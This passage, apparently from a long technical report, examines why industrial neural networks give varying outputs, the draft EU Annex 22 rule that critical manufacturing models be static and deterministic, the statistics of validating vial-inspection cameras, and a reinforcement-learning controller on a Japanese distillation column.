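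A different set-up could also explain how the network passed a test of deterministic behaviour and then scored 20% on repeatability. The functional testers may have fixed the seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. Every restart would then produce the same random numbers and the same first reading. But a hundred readings taken in a row without a restart would each use new random numbers, so they would differ. A production line runs for days without a restart, so the 20% would be the more relevant result.

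HVM Catapult suspects three causes: dropout that was still active, GPU (graphics processor, the usual chip for neural networks) operations that vary from run to run, and unstable floating-point arithmetic. Their effects differ enormously in size.

### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each step and scales up the rest to compensate. This keeps the network from depending on any single value. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, which takes one short command in PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks. If they forget, each reading uses a different random subset of these values.

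Suppose the thickness estimate is the sum of n equal contributions, and dropout removes each with probability p. Then

coefficient of variation = √( p / ((1 − p) n) ).

With 100 contributions and p = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.033, so readings of a 150 µm electrode would scatter by about 5 µm, almost as much as the network's whole error. A coefficient of 1.0 would require an extreme case, such as a single contribution that disappears half the time. In a real network, though, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, which makes the total smaller and the coefficient larger, especially if the output is a standardised value near zero.

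Some developers deliberately leave dropout on and use the scatter of many readings to measure uncertainty. A controller that takes only one reading is still subject to this random variation but can't use it to measure uncertainty.

### The order of additions

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven, and near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. Adding 1 to 10^8 therefore changes nothing, and the order of a sum affects its result:

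(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a less extreme example. Adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of the correct answer, zero.

A neural network adds up thousands of products to get each internal value, and a GPU divides this work among many cores. In some programs, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this effect, which many engineers blame for varying results, plays no part in the answers of language models, because producing an answer does not require this kind of addition. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits each time.

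The electrode network also uses convolutions, which slide a small filter along the signal. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) describes earlier work in which the choice of GPU algorithm for convolutions changed outputs, sometimes even on the same platform. The paper itself studies language models, so the electrode network would need its own test.

### Batch size

A GPU often processes several inputs together as a batch, and the software divides up the work in whatever way is quickest for that batch size. This can change the result for the same input, as *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a sum of four numbers. If the input is processed alone, two cores share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, one core adds the numbers from left to right, ((a + b) + c) + d. With a = 1, b = 10^8, c = −10^8 and d = 1 in single precision, the first method gives 0 and the second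 gives 1, while the correct answer is 2.

The same batch gives the same result every time. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Reproducible by Seed?* that exact replays matched to the last bit for six image-generation models. But nearly every image changed when it was generated in a batch instead of alone, even with the same request and seed.

Users of a shared system cannot see what else is in the batch, so its answers seem random to them. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a language model 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one difference can alter everything after it.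 The electrode network outputs one number per reading and does not feed it back in, so a rounding difference cannot grow in this way.

If the gauge processes one signal at a time, its batch size on the production line is always one. An investigator who later replays a day's signals in batches of 256 may still get slightly different readings from those in the log.

### New hardware or software

Different GPUs also add in different orders. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of the same matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU with 32-bit arithmetic. Where the results differed, the largest differences were between 0.3 and 5 millionths of the output scale. On a 150 µm electrode, 5 millionths is less than a nanometre. Differences can build up through the layers of a network,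 but even a thousandfold increase would leave them below a micrometre.

A restart alone can change how software does its arithmetic. Some software tests several methods when it starts and keeps the fastest, so small timing differences can change which method it keeps. Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on the same GPU, and it chose a different method for one of nine matrix shapes.

Coarser number formats make the effect larger. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a language model using 16-bit numbers whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on batch size, GPU count and GPU generation.

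Moving to another manufacturer's chip can cause errors unrelated to rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built 100,000 test models from pieces of real ones and compared their outputs on other manufacturers' chips with those on an NVIDIA chip, allowing for small numerical differences. The outputs matched in 99.8% of cases on AMD's chip, 99.6% on Intel's, 95% on Huawei's and 86% on Apple's. The causes of the mismatches included faulty implementations of individual operations. Random combinations of pieces probably expose more faults than an ordinary factory model would, so these figures are not failure rates for a production line, but they are a good reason to repeat the acceptance tests after changing chips.

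Converting a model for a small computer carries a similar risk. *Scalpel* (2025) examined lightweight software for running neural networks in cars and traced 21 faults that produced invalid or inconsistent outputs. Ten of them arose because the software did not support settings that the original model used.

Rounding is therefore much too small to explain a coefficient of 1.0, unless the network contains an unstable step such as a division by a number near zero. Dropout is the more likely cause. WMG could check by switching it off and running the same input again. If the readings still differed by more than a tiny amount, WMG could then run the network on an ordinary processor with a fixed order of operations.

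### What determinism costs

Switching off dropout doesn't slow the model down, but fixing the order of additions does, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

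Later measurements of the slowdown from determinism vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order operations cut the amount of text produced per second by up to 74%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that response time rose by only about 1.8% on fixed hardware and software. Determinism can also slow responses for users who don't need it. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required determinism slowed a batch of eleven by 56%.

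Zhao and colleagues recovered much of the speed by filling every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the fast methods always add in the same order. They also processed each new prompt on its own. Output was 15% to 324% higher than with fixed-order operations. Filling batches wastes computing power on a server with few users, but it suits a production line, where the number of sensors is known. If four cameras share a computer, the software can always process four images, using blank ones for cameras with nothing to inspect. The method doesn't guarantee identical results after the hardware or library version changes.

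The electrode gauge can tolerate slower readings. If deterministic computation slowed the gauge as much as it slowed Thinking Machines Lab's model, a reading would take about 17 milliseconds, and the foil would move 28 mm between readings instead of 18 mm.

A server setting labelled "deterministic" may still give different outputs for the same input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of two widely used language-model servers. Three gave matching outputs in every test on one of Meta's Llama models, but all four produced mismatches on one of Google's Gemma models in every kind of test, from changed batch sizes to the reuse of stored results. The team built its own server, with computer-checked proofs of its determinism. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of the other two servers.

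### A robot that takes commands in plain language

Another source of variation in language models is that they usually pick each token at random from the more probable ones. HVM Catapult tested a language model that controls a mobile robot for safety inspections in construction, rail and agriculture. An operator types a request in ordinary language, and the model translates it into commands for the robot.

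| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct output for valid commands | 88% |
| Consistency | 65% |
| Handling of unclear commands | 17% |
| Safe handling of invalid commands | 81% |

HVM Catapult does not name the model, so these figures do not describe current language models. The consistency score is also hard to interpret because the test covered both repeatability and stability under varied conditions, which are different properties. Elsewhere, HVM Catapult refers to a 35% error rate in valid commands, which fits the 65% but contradicts the 88%.

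Even 88% is low for a robot that must carry out a series of commands. If errors were independent, an inspection with 20 commands would finish without an error only about 8% of the time.

Making the model always choose the most probable token would remove the random choice, but it would not fix the 17%, because the robot would carry out the wrong command every time it received the same unclear request. HVM Catapult recommends a controlled vocabulary to prevent unclear requests, and wants an operator to supervise or approve all commands until the system improves. The operator's approval is the fallback, and it works only if the operator can tell from the proposed command what the robot will do.

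### Training the same network twice

A factory with a repeatable network will still have to train another one eventually, for instance when the electrode coating changes. A seed can fix the random starting numbers and the order of the data, but small arithmetic differences can still grow over many training steps. Conde and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a single bit of the starting values led to a very different final model. But training can be repeated exactly, even for very large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* gives the example of DeepSeek-V4, a language model whose developers made its training deterministic from end to end.

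Repeating a training run exactly helps only if the data stay the same. Factories mostly retrain because the data have changed, and then no random seed will reproduce the old network. The new network may have the same test score and still behave differently.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. These models may have learned different rules that happen to agree under those conditions. The team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, then tested them on normal and degraded pictures.

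| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models' scores on normal images barely predicted which would do better on degraded ones. All of them lost accuracy under distribution shift, but the size of the loss depended partly on the seed. The same happened with ten models that detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina. They performed similarly on the camera types in their training data but differently on a new type. A factory that replaces its inspection camera could have the same problem.

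Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured a much larger spread. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and used a program that tries to prove that no tiny change to an image can alter the answer. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images with such a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share of images with a proof. The accuracies were similar partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy. The result still shows that a factory cannot infer robustness from accuracy.

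Industrial measurements that vary only the seed are hard to find. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, come fairly close with 15,588 images of used gearbox parts. When the images were divided randomly into training and test sets, every fully trained model had an average F1 score above 96%, with a standard deviation below 0.4%. When the test images showed a category of part absent from training, average scores fell to between 63% and 71%, and the spread grew. But each run also used different test parts, so the spread is not due to training alone. *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) examined surface defects with few labelled examples, varying both the starting values and the division of the data. For one type of model, the standard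 deviation of accuracy reached 11%.

A factory can protect itself by training several networks, testing each one outside normal conditions, and archiving the selected network's file. It should then test that network again on new data, because the top scorer may have done well by chance. In Le and Cao's experiment, a digit network that did well on one half of the test images nearly always did well on the other half. With the Mars pictures, scores on the two halves were only weakly related.

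### What repeatability is worth

Suppose the gauge reports 150 µm for a strip that later turns out to be 120 µm thick. If the factory has stored the signal, the process settings and the versions of the model and software, an engineer can reproduce the wrong reading and then change one input at a time to find the cause. If readings from the same input varied randomly by 5 µm, small effects would be hard to see.

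The log has to include everything the model receives. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different answers on different GPUs. The answers differed because a template had inserted the current date and the tests ran over two days.

Retesting also takes far fewer runs when readings are repeatable. After a software update, an engineer can run stored signals through the old and new versions, and any difference must come from the update. If each reading scattered by 5 µm, distinguishing a 0.5 µm shift on one signal from chance would take nearly 800 repeats per version.

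Neither use always requires bit-identical results. A difference of a nanometre doesn't matter for a gauge with an error of almost 6 µm, so a tolerance of perhaps 0.1 µm would be enough. Tiny differences matter more when the output is a decision, as with the caliper that scores 0.701 and then 0.699. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) says that a numerical difference in classifying medical images is harmless when one diagnosis scores far above the others, but not when it changes which diagnosis scores highest. The draft EU rule for medicines requires critical models to be deterministic.

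But a repeatable gauge is not necessarily accurate, and Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not require correct outputs. If WMG measured accuracy with dropout off, as the small error suggests, making the gauge repeatable will leave that error at 5.74 µm.

A repeatable network can also change its answer when the input changes very slightly. Le and Cao's digit networks read more than 99% of digits correctly, but for almost half of the images on average, there was no proof that a very slight change would leave the answer the same. In a factory, two measurements of the same part are never exactly alike, since the probe moves a little and the sensor adds noise. Replaying a stored signal leaves out this variation. Engineers should therefore also measure the same strip perhaps 30 times, removing and replacing it each time, to catch faults such as a loose probe that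 the replay test would miss.

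## Making medicines: the draft EU rule that critical models be fixed and deterministic

Medicine makers, unlike battery makers, may not be free to decide how closely a gauge must repeat its readings. They follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules meant to ensure that every batch is safe and of the approved quality. Inspectors check compliance in the factory and expect manufacturers to show with documented tests, called validation, that equipment and software work as intended.

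PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft from July 2025, would add rules for artificial intelligence to the EU's GMP guidelines. PIC/S is a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, with 57 participating authorities in January 2026. It wrote the draft with inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to keep their standards aligned, according to its *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). IFPMA, an industry association, points out in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) that the EU's annexes are regulation and not just guidance, and that countries outside the EU may adopt Annex 22 through PIC/S.

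### Which models the draft allows

The draft applies to components trained on data and used in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A clear example is a model that checks camera images of filled vials for cracks and particles. Some countries require every filled injectable to be inspected. IFPMA reports that human inspectors can be a bottleneck and that conventional image software often rejects many good vials.

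A critical model must be static, meaning it does not learn from new data during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. Adaptive and probabilistic models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should generative AI or large language models. Manufacturers may use generative models in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

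The line between critical and non-critical therefore decides whether some models are allowed at all. The engineering society ISPE (2025) objected in its submission that the draft does not define what makes an impact direct. This leaves the status of some tools unclear, such as one that reads reports of production faults and proposes how serious each one is. The tool never touches the medicine, and a quality team approves its proposals, but a serious fault that it underrates may go uninvestigated. ISPE also pointed out that existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact, and machine builders have five performance levels. Under the draft, manufacturers should match their effort to the risk, but they could not use a probabilistic model in critical work, however much effort they made.

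The draft also needs to define "identical outputs". Rounding can change a camera's crack score in the seventh digit when the batch size changes, even if the camera rejects the same vials. The draft sets no tolerance and does not specify whether the output is the score or the decision to reject a vial. A language model can return the same text every time if its operator freezes it, switches off random word choice and fixes the order of additions. Such a model would be static and deterministic, but the draft would still exclude it by name, so the objection to language models must rest on something other than varying outputs.

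### What a manufacturer would have to do

Keeping the model static and deterministic serves reproducibility. Most of the other duties serve robustness. Here they are in the draft's order, with a vial camera as the example:

| Duty | On a vial camera | Serves |
|---|---|---|
| Describe all common and rare inputs and divide them into subgroups | Clear and amber glass, each type of defect, each filling line | Robustness |
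| Set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process replaced | Miss no more cracks than the human inspectors do | Robustness |
| Keep test data independent of development | Test on vials that played no part in training | Robustness |
| Set a confidence threshold and consider an "undecided" outcome | Give no verdict on an unclear shadow | Fallback |
| Control changes and decide whether to retest | Assess the effect of a new lamp before using it | Reproducibility |
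| Monitor performance and inputs | Watch for a fading lamp or a new tint of glass | Robustness |

Subgroups can include production sites. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes why this matters, using the case of a tool that proposed risk ratings for production faults. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Reports from packaging lacked words such as "sterile", so the tool rated all of them low or medium, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved the ratings because each one looked reasonable. The error was discovered only when a periodic review compared several months of ratings by site.

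The clause on acceptance criteria forces a manufacturer to measure how well the people the model would replace perform. Most organisations have never done this, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026). The resulting target may be lenient. If inspectors miss 20% of the faintest cracks, a camera that also misses 20% of them would satisfy the clause.

To get independent test data, the manufacturer can collect new samples after training ends or set some aside before it starts. Developers must never have had access to the samples set aside. The draft forbids copies outside a controlled store and requires a record of every access and every use in a test. Counting the uses matters because a team that tries twenty versions on the same vials and keeps the best one has started to fit the model to those vials. The separation generally applies to the physical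 object, so a new photograph of a vial from the training set does not count as new test data. If a small company cannot keep its testers and developers apart, anyone who may have seen the test data can work on training only when paired with a colleague who has not.

The draft also calls for recording which features led to each decision in the test, for instance as a heat map, and reviewing them as part of approving the results. This review can show that a camera is reacting to the label instead of the crack, but as with the bolt detector and the ultrasound reader, passing it is not evidence of robustness.

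The draft annex requires little fallback planning. When a model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer only has to consider an "undecided" outcome. The annex does not specify who inspects the vial in that case, or what replaces the model if monitoring finds drift. For a vial camera, this gap is easy to fill because the line can stop or people can inspect the vials by hand.

Change control covers the model, the surrounding system, the process and the objects that the model examines. If the glass supplier changes the tint, the manufacturer must evaluate whether to retest the camera and fully justify any decision not to. The draft does not require training to be reproducible. It treats a retrained model as another change to evaluate, so the manufacturer does not have to make two training runs match.

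A manufacturer may also test the model less and rely more on a person who makes the final decision. It must then document that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as in any manual process, and keep records. In critical processes, the person may have to check every output. ISPE considers that too prescriptive and suggests automated monitoring, with an expert stepping in when something looks abnormal. Bhandari's case partly supports ISPE. People had approved every rating without noticing the error, which a program could have found by comparing sites if somebody had thought to include that check.

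### How many defective vials a test needs

Each subgroup in the test has to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft gives no number. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1% of hairline cracks. If the true miss rate were 1%, the camera would catch all of n cracked vials with probability 0.99^n. The test needs enough vials to bring this probability down to 5%:

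0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The manufacturer therefore needs 299 cracked vials, in line with the rule of three, and the camera must catch every one. With ten subgroups of defects, the manufacturer needs 2,990 defective vials.

Passing such a test takes a much better camera than the target suggests. A camera with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would catch all 299 vials in one subgroup with a probability of 74%, but all 2,990 with a probability of only 5%. The manufacturer can allow a few misses and keep the same confidence if it tests more vials:

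| Misses allowed per subgroup | Vials per subgroup | Vials for ten subgroups | Chance that the 0.1% camera passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 42% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,280 | 77% |

The 95% applies to each subgroup separately. If the camera missed 1% of the defects in all ten subgroups, the probability that at least one would still pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. To hold that probability to 5%, the camera would have to inspect about 530 vials per subgroup, or 5,300 in total, without a miss.

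Defective vials are harder to collect than good ones. If one vial in 100,000 has a hairline crack, a line that fills 200,000 vials a day takes five months to produce 299 cracked vials. Staff can crack vials on purpose, but those cracks may look different from the ones the line produces. The draft does not recommend generating test data with AI. The manufacturer also cannot photograph 30 cracked vials ten times each and count them as 300, because the pictures show the same 30 cracks.

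Ten subgroups is a modest number, since five types of defect in two colours of glass on three filling lines make 30 combinations, which would need 8,970 defective vials. The manufacturer can avoid needing most of these vials by arguing that the filling line makes no difference to how defects look, but it must then defend that argument to an inspector.

The number of defective vials needed depends heavily on the target miss rate. If the manufacturer only has to show a miss rate below 20%, to match its inspectors, 14 cracked vials with no misses are enough. For ten subgroups, the same draft can require 2,990 defective vials under a strict reading but only 140 under a lenient one.

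### Whether determinism can stand in for control

Mullan, Dayton and Stauffer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Validated State*, defend the restriction to fixed, deterministic methods. They would allow a machine to learn while engineers develop a test method, provided the engineers lock the method before validation. Their example is a leak tester for sealed medicine packages. Its software explores many test conditions and proposes pass/fail limits, and the engineers then fix every setting. Any later change requires a new validation.

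Mullan and colleagues would keep neural networks out of validated measurements altogether, because nobody can retrace how a network arrives at its result. The draft is less strict on this point and would accept a fixed network if the manufacturer records and reviews the features behind its decisions. Mullan and colleagues also argue that an opaque algorithm cannot assure repeatability, but a frozen network can repeat its output bit for bit even though nobody understands how it works.

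Besides making investigations and retests easier, determinism stops people from repeating an inspection until they like the answer. If a probabilistic camera passes a certain cracked vial 5% of the time, an operator who runs it five times and keeps the most favourable result has a 23% chance of passing it. A written procedure could forbid this and the software could log every run, but with a deterministic camera, repeating the inspection would not change the result.

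But a deterministic camera that misses a crack in a stored image will miss it on every replay. Drapeau describes validation as a claim about continuity, that test results remain meaningful because tomorrow's system is connected closely enough to the one tested. Freezing the model and controlling changes directly support that claim, while identical outputs add little. Drapeau notes that the industry already validates methods with natural variation, such as tests of a drug's potency on living cells. It sets limits for the variation and checks that the results stay within them.

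### Whether statistical limits could replace it

In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, Klimas proposes qualifying models the way the industry qualifies human inspectors. The precedent is the Knapp method for visual inspection, in which inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly to estimate each container's probability of rejection. An automated system is acceptable if it performs at least as well as the inspectors on those containers. Klimas would extend this to other probabilistic models, with acceptance limits that match the possible harm, regular requalification and an investigation whenever performance drifts.

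The arithmetic supports this for a frozen model that passes or fails each vial, because the 299-vial calculation does not depend on determinism. Chance affects which vials end up in the test and, for a probabilistic camera, also each verdict. But if the average miss rate is 1% and the runs are independent, either type of camera has the same 5% probability of catching 299 randomly chosen cracked vials in a row. A manufacturer could therefore hold both to the same limit with the same number of vials.

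Repeated runs on one vial measure how much its verdict varies. They can also reduce misses, but as with the person detector's successive frames, the gain depends on whether the misses are independent, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose a camera misses 10% of cracks, and the line runs each vial three times and rejects it if any run finds a crack. The miss rate would fall to 0.1% if the misses were independent, but would stay at 10% if every run missed the same cracks. To find the actual rate, the manufacturer has to test the complete three-run procedure on enough different vials.

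The comparison with people has limits, some of which Klimas acknowledges. A model's unexpected errors can be more abrupt and more systemic than a person's, and ten production lines running the same model share all its blind spots, whereas ten inspectors have different ones. Klimas accepts that probabilistic models may have to remain barred from some uses, such as irreversible batch-release decisions or autonomous control with no independent check.

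Adaptive models are much harder to cover with statistical limits, because each update creates a model that nobody has tested. IFPMA suggests that regulators could approve in advance a plan that sets performance criteria for every update. Under such a plan, a camera that updates itself weekly would need 2,990 new defective vials a week to test ten subgroups, or about 155,000 a year. It could be tested on old vials again, but each reuse would make a pass weaker evidence.

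Generative models raise other problems, because their output may be a paragraph explaining the cause of a fault rather than a pass or fail result for a vial. ISPE suggests measures such as relevance, coherence and the Brier score, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. Measuring relevance and coherence would not reveal that a well-written explanation names the wrong cause, so the manufacturer needs cases with known answers and experts who can recognise a wrong answer.

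Drapeau identifies four duties in the draft that are difficult to meet with a generative model:

- **Test data:** A manufacturer cannot inspect the text on which a supplier trained the model, so it cannot prove that the test cases were absent. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the draft accepts test data collected after training. Fault reports written after the model's release would qualify, unless they closely resemble older ones that were in the training text.
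- **Explanation:** A model that explains its answer produces more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
- **Confidence:** The probability that a language model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so it is a poor basis for an "undecided" outcome.
- **Change control:** A supplier can change a model that it hosts without the manufacturer noticing. A manufacturer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can avoid this.

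These are better reasons for caution than varying outputs, and they would remain even if the model always gave the same answer. Drapeau proposes qualifying each person for a specific task with a specific version of the system, and repeating the qualification when the person, task or version changes. The test would include planted errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, which the reviewer has to find under realistic time pressure. Like adding calipers with known defects to the flagged pile, this would give the manufacturer a measured detection rate instead of proof that the reviewer attended training.

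Reviewers need such a test because people tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it thoroughly, a habit known as automation bias. IFPMA warns that the humanlike output of language models may make this bias more common. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA's own draft guidance takes a different approach from Annex 22, calling for evidence, in proportion to the risk, that a model is credible for a defined use.

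### The consultation and the state of the draft

The consultation ended on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) notes of a February meeting with industry. At that meeting, industry associations asked to be allowed to use generative AI in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators took no position. IFPMA said the draft was worded "very prescriptively and restrictively", and ISPE wanted it to set expectations for adaptive and probabilistic models instead of excluding them. These organisations represent companies and professionals who want to use the technology, so their support does not show that it is safe.

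EMA has nevertheless begun to reconsider. *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' working group, said the drafting group would decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models. If it did, the rule would depend on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and on how far the manufacturer can reduce the risk.

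To gather evidence, EMA held a workshop with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed one for the drafting group on 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions about guardrails, the technical and organisational controls around a model. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, how they stay effective when the model changes, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to generative AI whatever the controls. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers nominated by EFPIA, PDA and ISPE lead all six topics. EFPIA represents drug companies, and PDA and ISPE are professional societies for the industry. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and expects the workshop to produce a report.

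EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text of Annex 22 to the European Commission, together with revised rules on computerised systems and documentation. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, and PIC/S had announced no adoption in its news up to 12 November. The exclusion of probabilistic and generative models is therefore still a proposal in early December 2026 and binds no manufacturer. Even a final annex would probably not apply immediately. The revised GMP annex on reference samples, which the Commission published on 23 June 2026, took effect three months later.

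## A chemical plant steered by reinforcement learning

A distillation column, like the melt on the caliper line, still needs control when its controller fails, whereas a vial line can stop while somebody inspects an unclear vial. The column boils a liquid mixture continuously, so that the substance with the lower boiling point rises as vapour and leaves at the top. If its valves close suddenly or freeze in place, the feed may keep filling the column, or the heat may keep boiling a shrinking pool of liquid, so a substitute often has to take over within minutes.

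A learned controller has operated two valves on such a column at Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, supplied the controller.

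### The 35-day trial and what followed

The plant had tried and failed to automate these two valves by conventional means, so operators set them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report on a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. The operators had to keep the liquid level steady and the butadiene pure while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Rain or snow could suddenly cool the column and upset the balance.

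Yokogawa (2022) reported that the learned controller ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that the products met their specifications. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's permanent adoption after almost a year in which the outdoor temperature had varied by about 40°C. The companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving on the whole column may be much smaller. For example, if that steam was a quarter of the column's total, total consumption would fall by 10%.

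The companies reported these results themselves, and both benefit from a success. Their announcements leave out the process data, the limits on the valves and how many times operators have switched the controller off. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started up after the shutdown in April 2022. These accounts of the controller's robustness seem to conflict unless they refer to different shutdowns.

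Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so the rule of three gives 95% confidence that such problems occur less than once in 11,700 hours. That rate only just reaches PL a, the weakest level for safety functions. The hours also come from one column and probably from more than one version of the model. The record is good for a process controller, but the plant still needs separate protection.

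Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial results in which the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa then made AI functions, including support for AI control, a standard part of its CENTUM control system from 19 November 2026 (Yokogawa, 2026). Other plants can now buy such a controller without an 18-month project like the one that preceded the end of the Yokkaichi trial.

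### How the controller learns

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. At each step, the controller reads the state of the process, such as the level, temperatures and flows. It then outputs an action, here a position for each valve. The simulator calculates what happens next and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions from states, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

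G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. If they didn't count at all, the best policy might save steam now and let the column overfill an hour later.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. "Factorial" means that it handles the valves' actions separately where possible, which reduces the number of combinations it has to consider. With ten possible positions per valve, two valves have 100 combinations and six have a million.

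Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, considers the design of the reward the key to the method. The companies' announcements don't give theirs, but a simple one might be

r = −(d/5)² − 0.2s,

where d is the deviation of the level from its target in per cent and s is the steam flow in tonnes per hour. Saving a tonne an hour is then worth as much as avoiding a deviation of 2.2%, so training would favour a policy that lets the level stray that far to save the tonne. If the engineers wrote 2 instead of 0.2, the acceptable deviation would rise to 7.1%. The Yokkaichi controller is supposed to hold the level within 5%.

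The Yokkaichi controller sets the valves directly, whereas in many other designs the learned component only adjusts the target of an ordinary controller. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes a learned policy that changes a reactor's target temperature, up to a maximum of 365 K. In four tests, the policy reduced the deviation from the intended temperature by between 0.3% and 37.7%. If such a policy stops working, the ordinary controller can keep using the last valid target.

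*GP–RL–MPC* (2026) adds learning to model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model of the plant to compare possible actions and choose one. The learned part estimates how good the resulting state will be and how uncertain that estimate is. In one test, the method controls a simulated reactor whose feed concentration changes at random and whose product breaks down if it reacts further. A plant could in principle fall back on the predictive controller without the learned estimate, but a simulation cannot show how well that would work with real valves and faulty sensors.

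### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa and JSR let the controller operate the column only after several checks:

1. Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it.
2. Engineers fed past operating data to the controller and examined its output, including its response to past problems.
3. They repeated this with live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with the proposed valve settings.
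4. For six months, operators reviewed the proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
5. The companies connected the controller to the valves, kept the existing safety functions and planned what to do if it malfunctioned.

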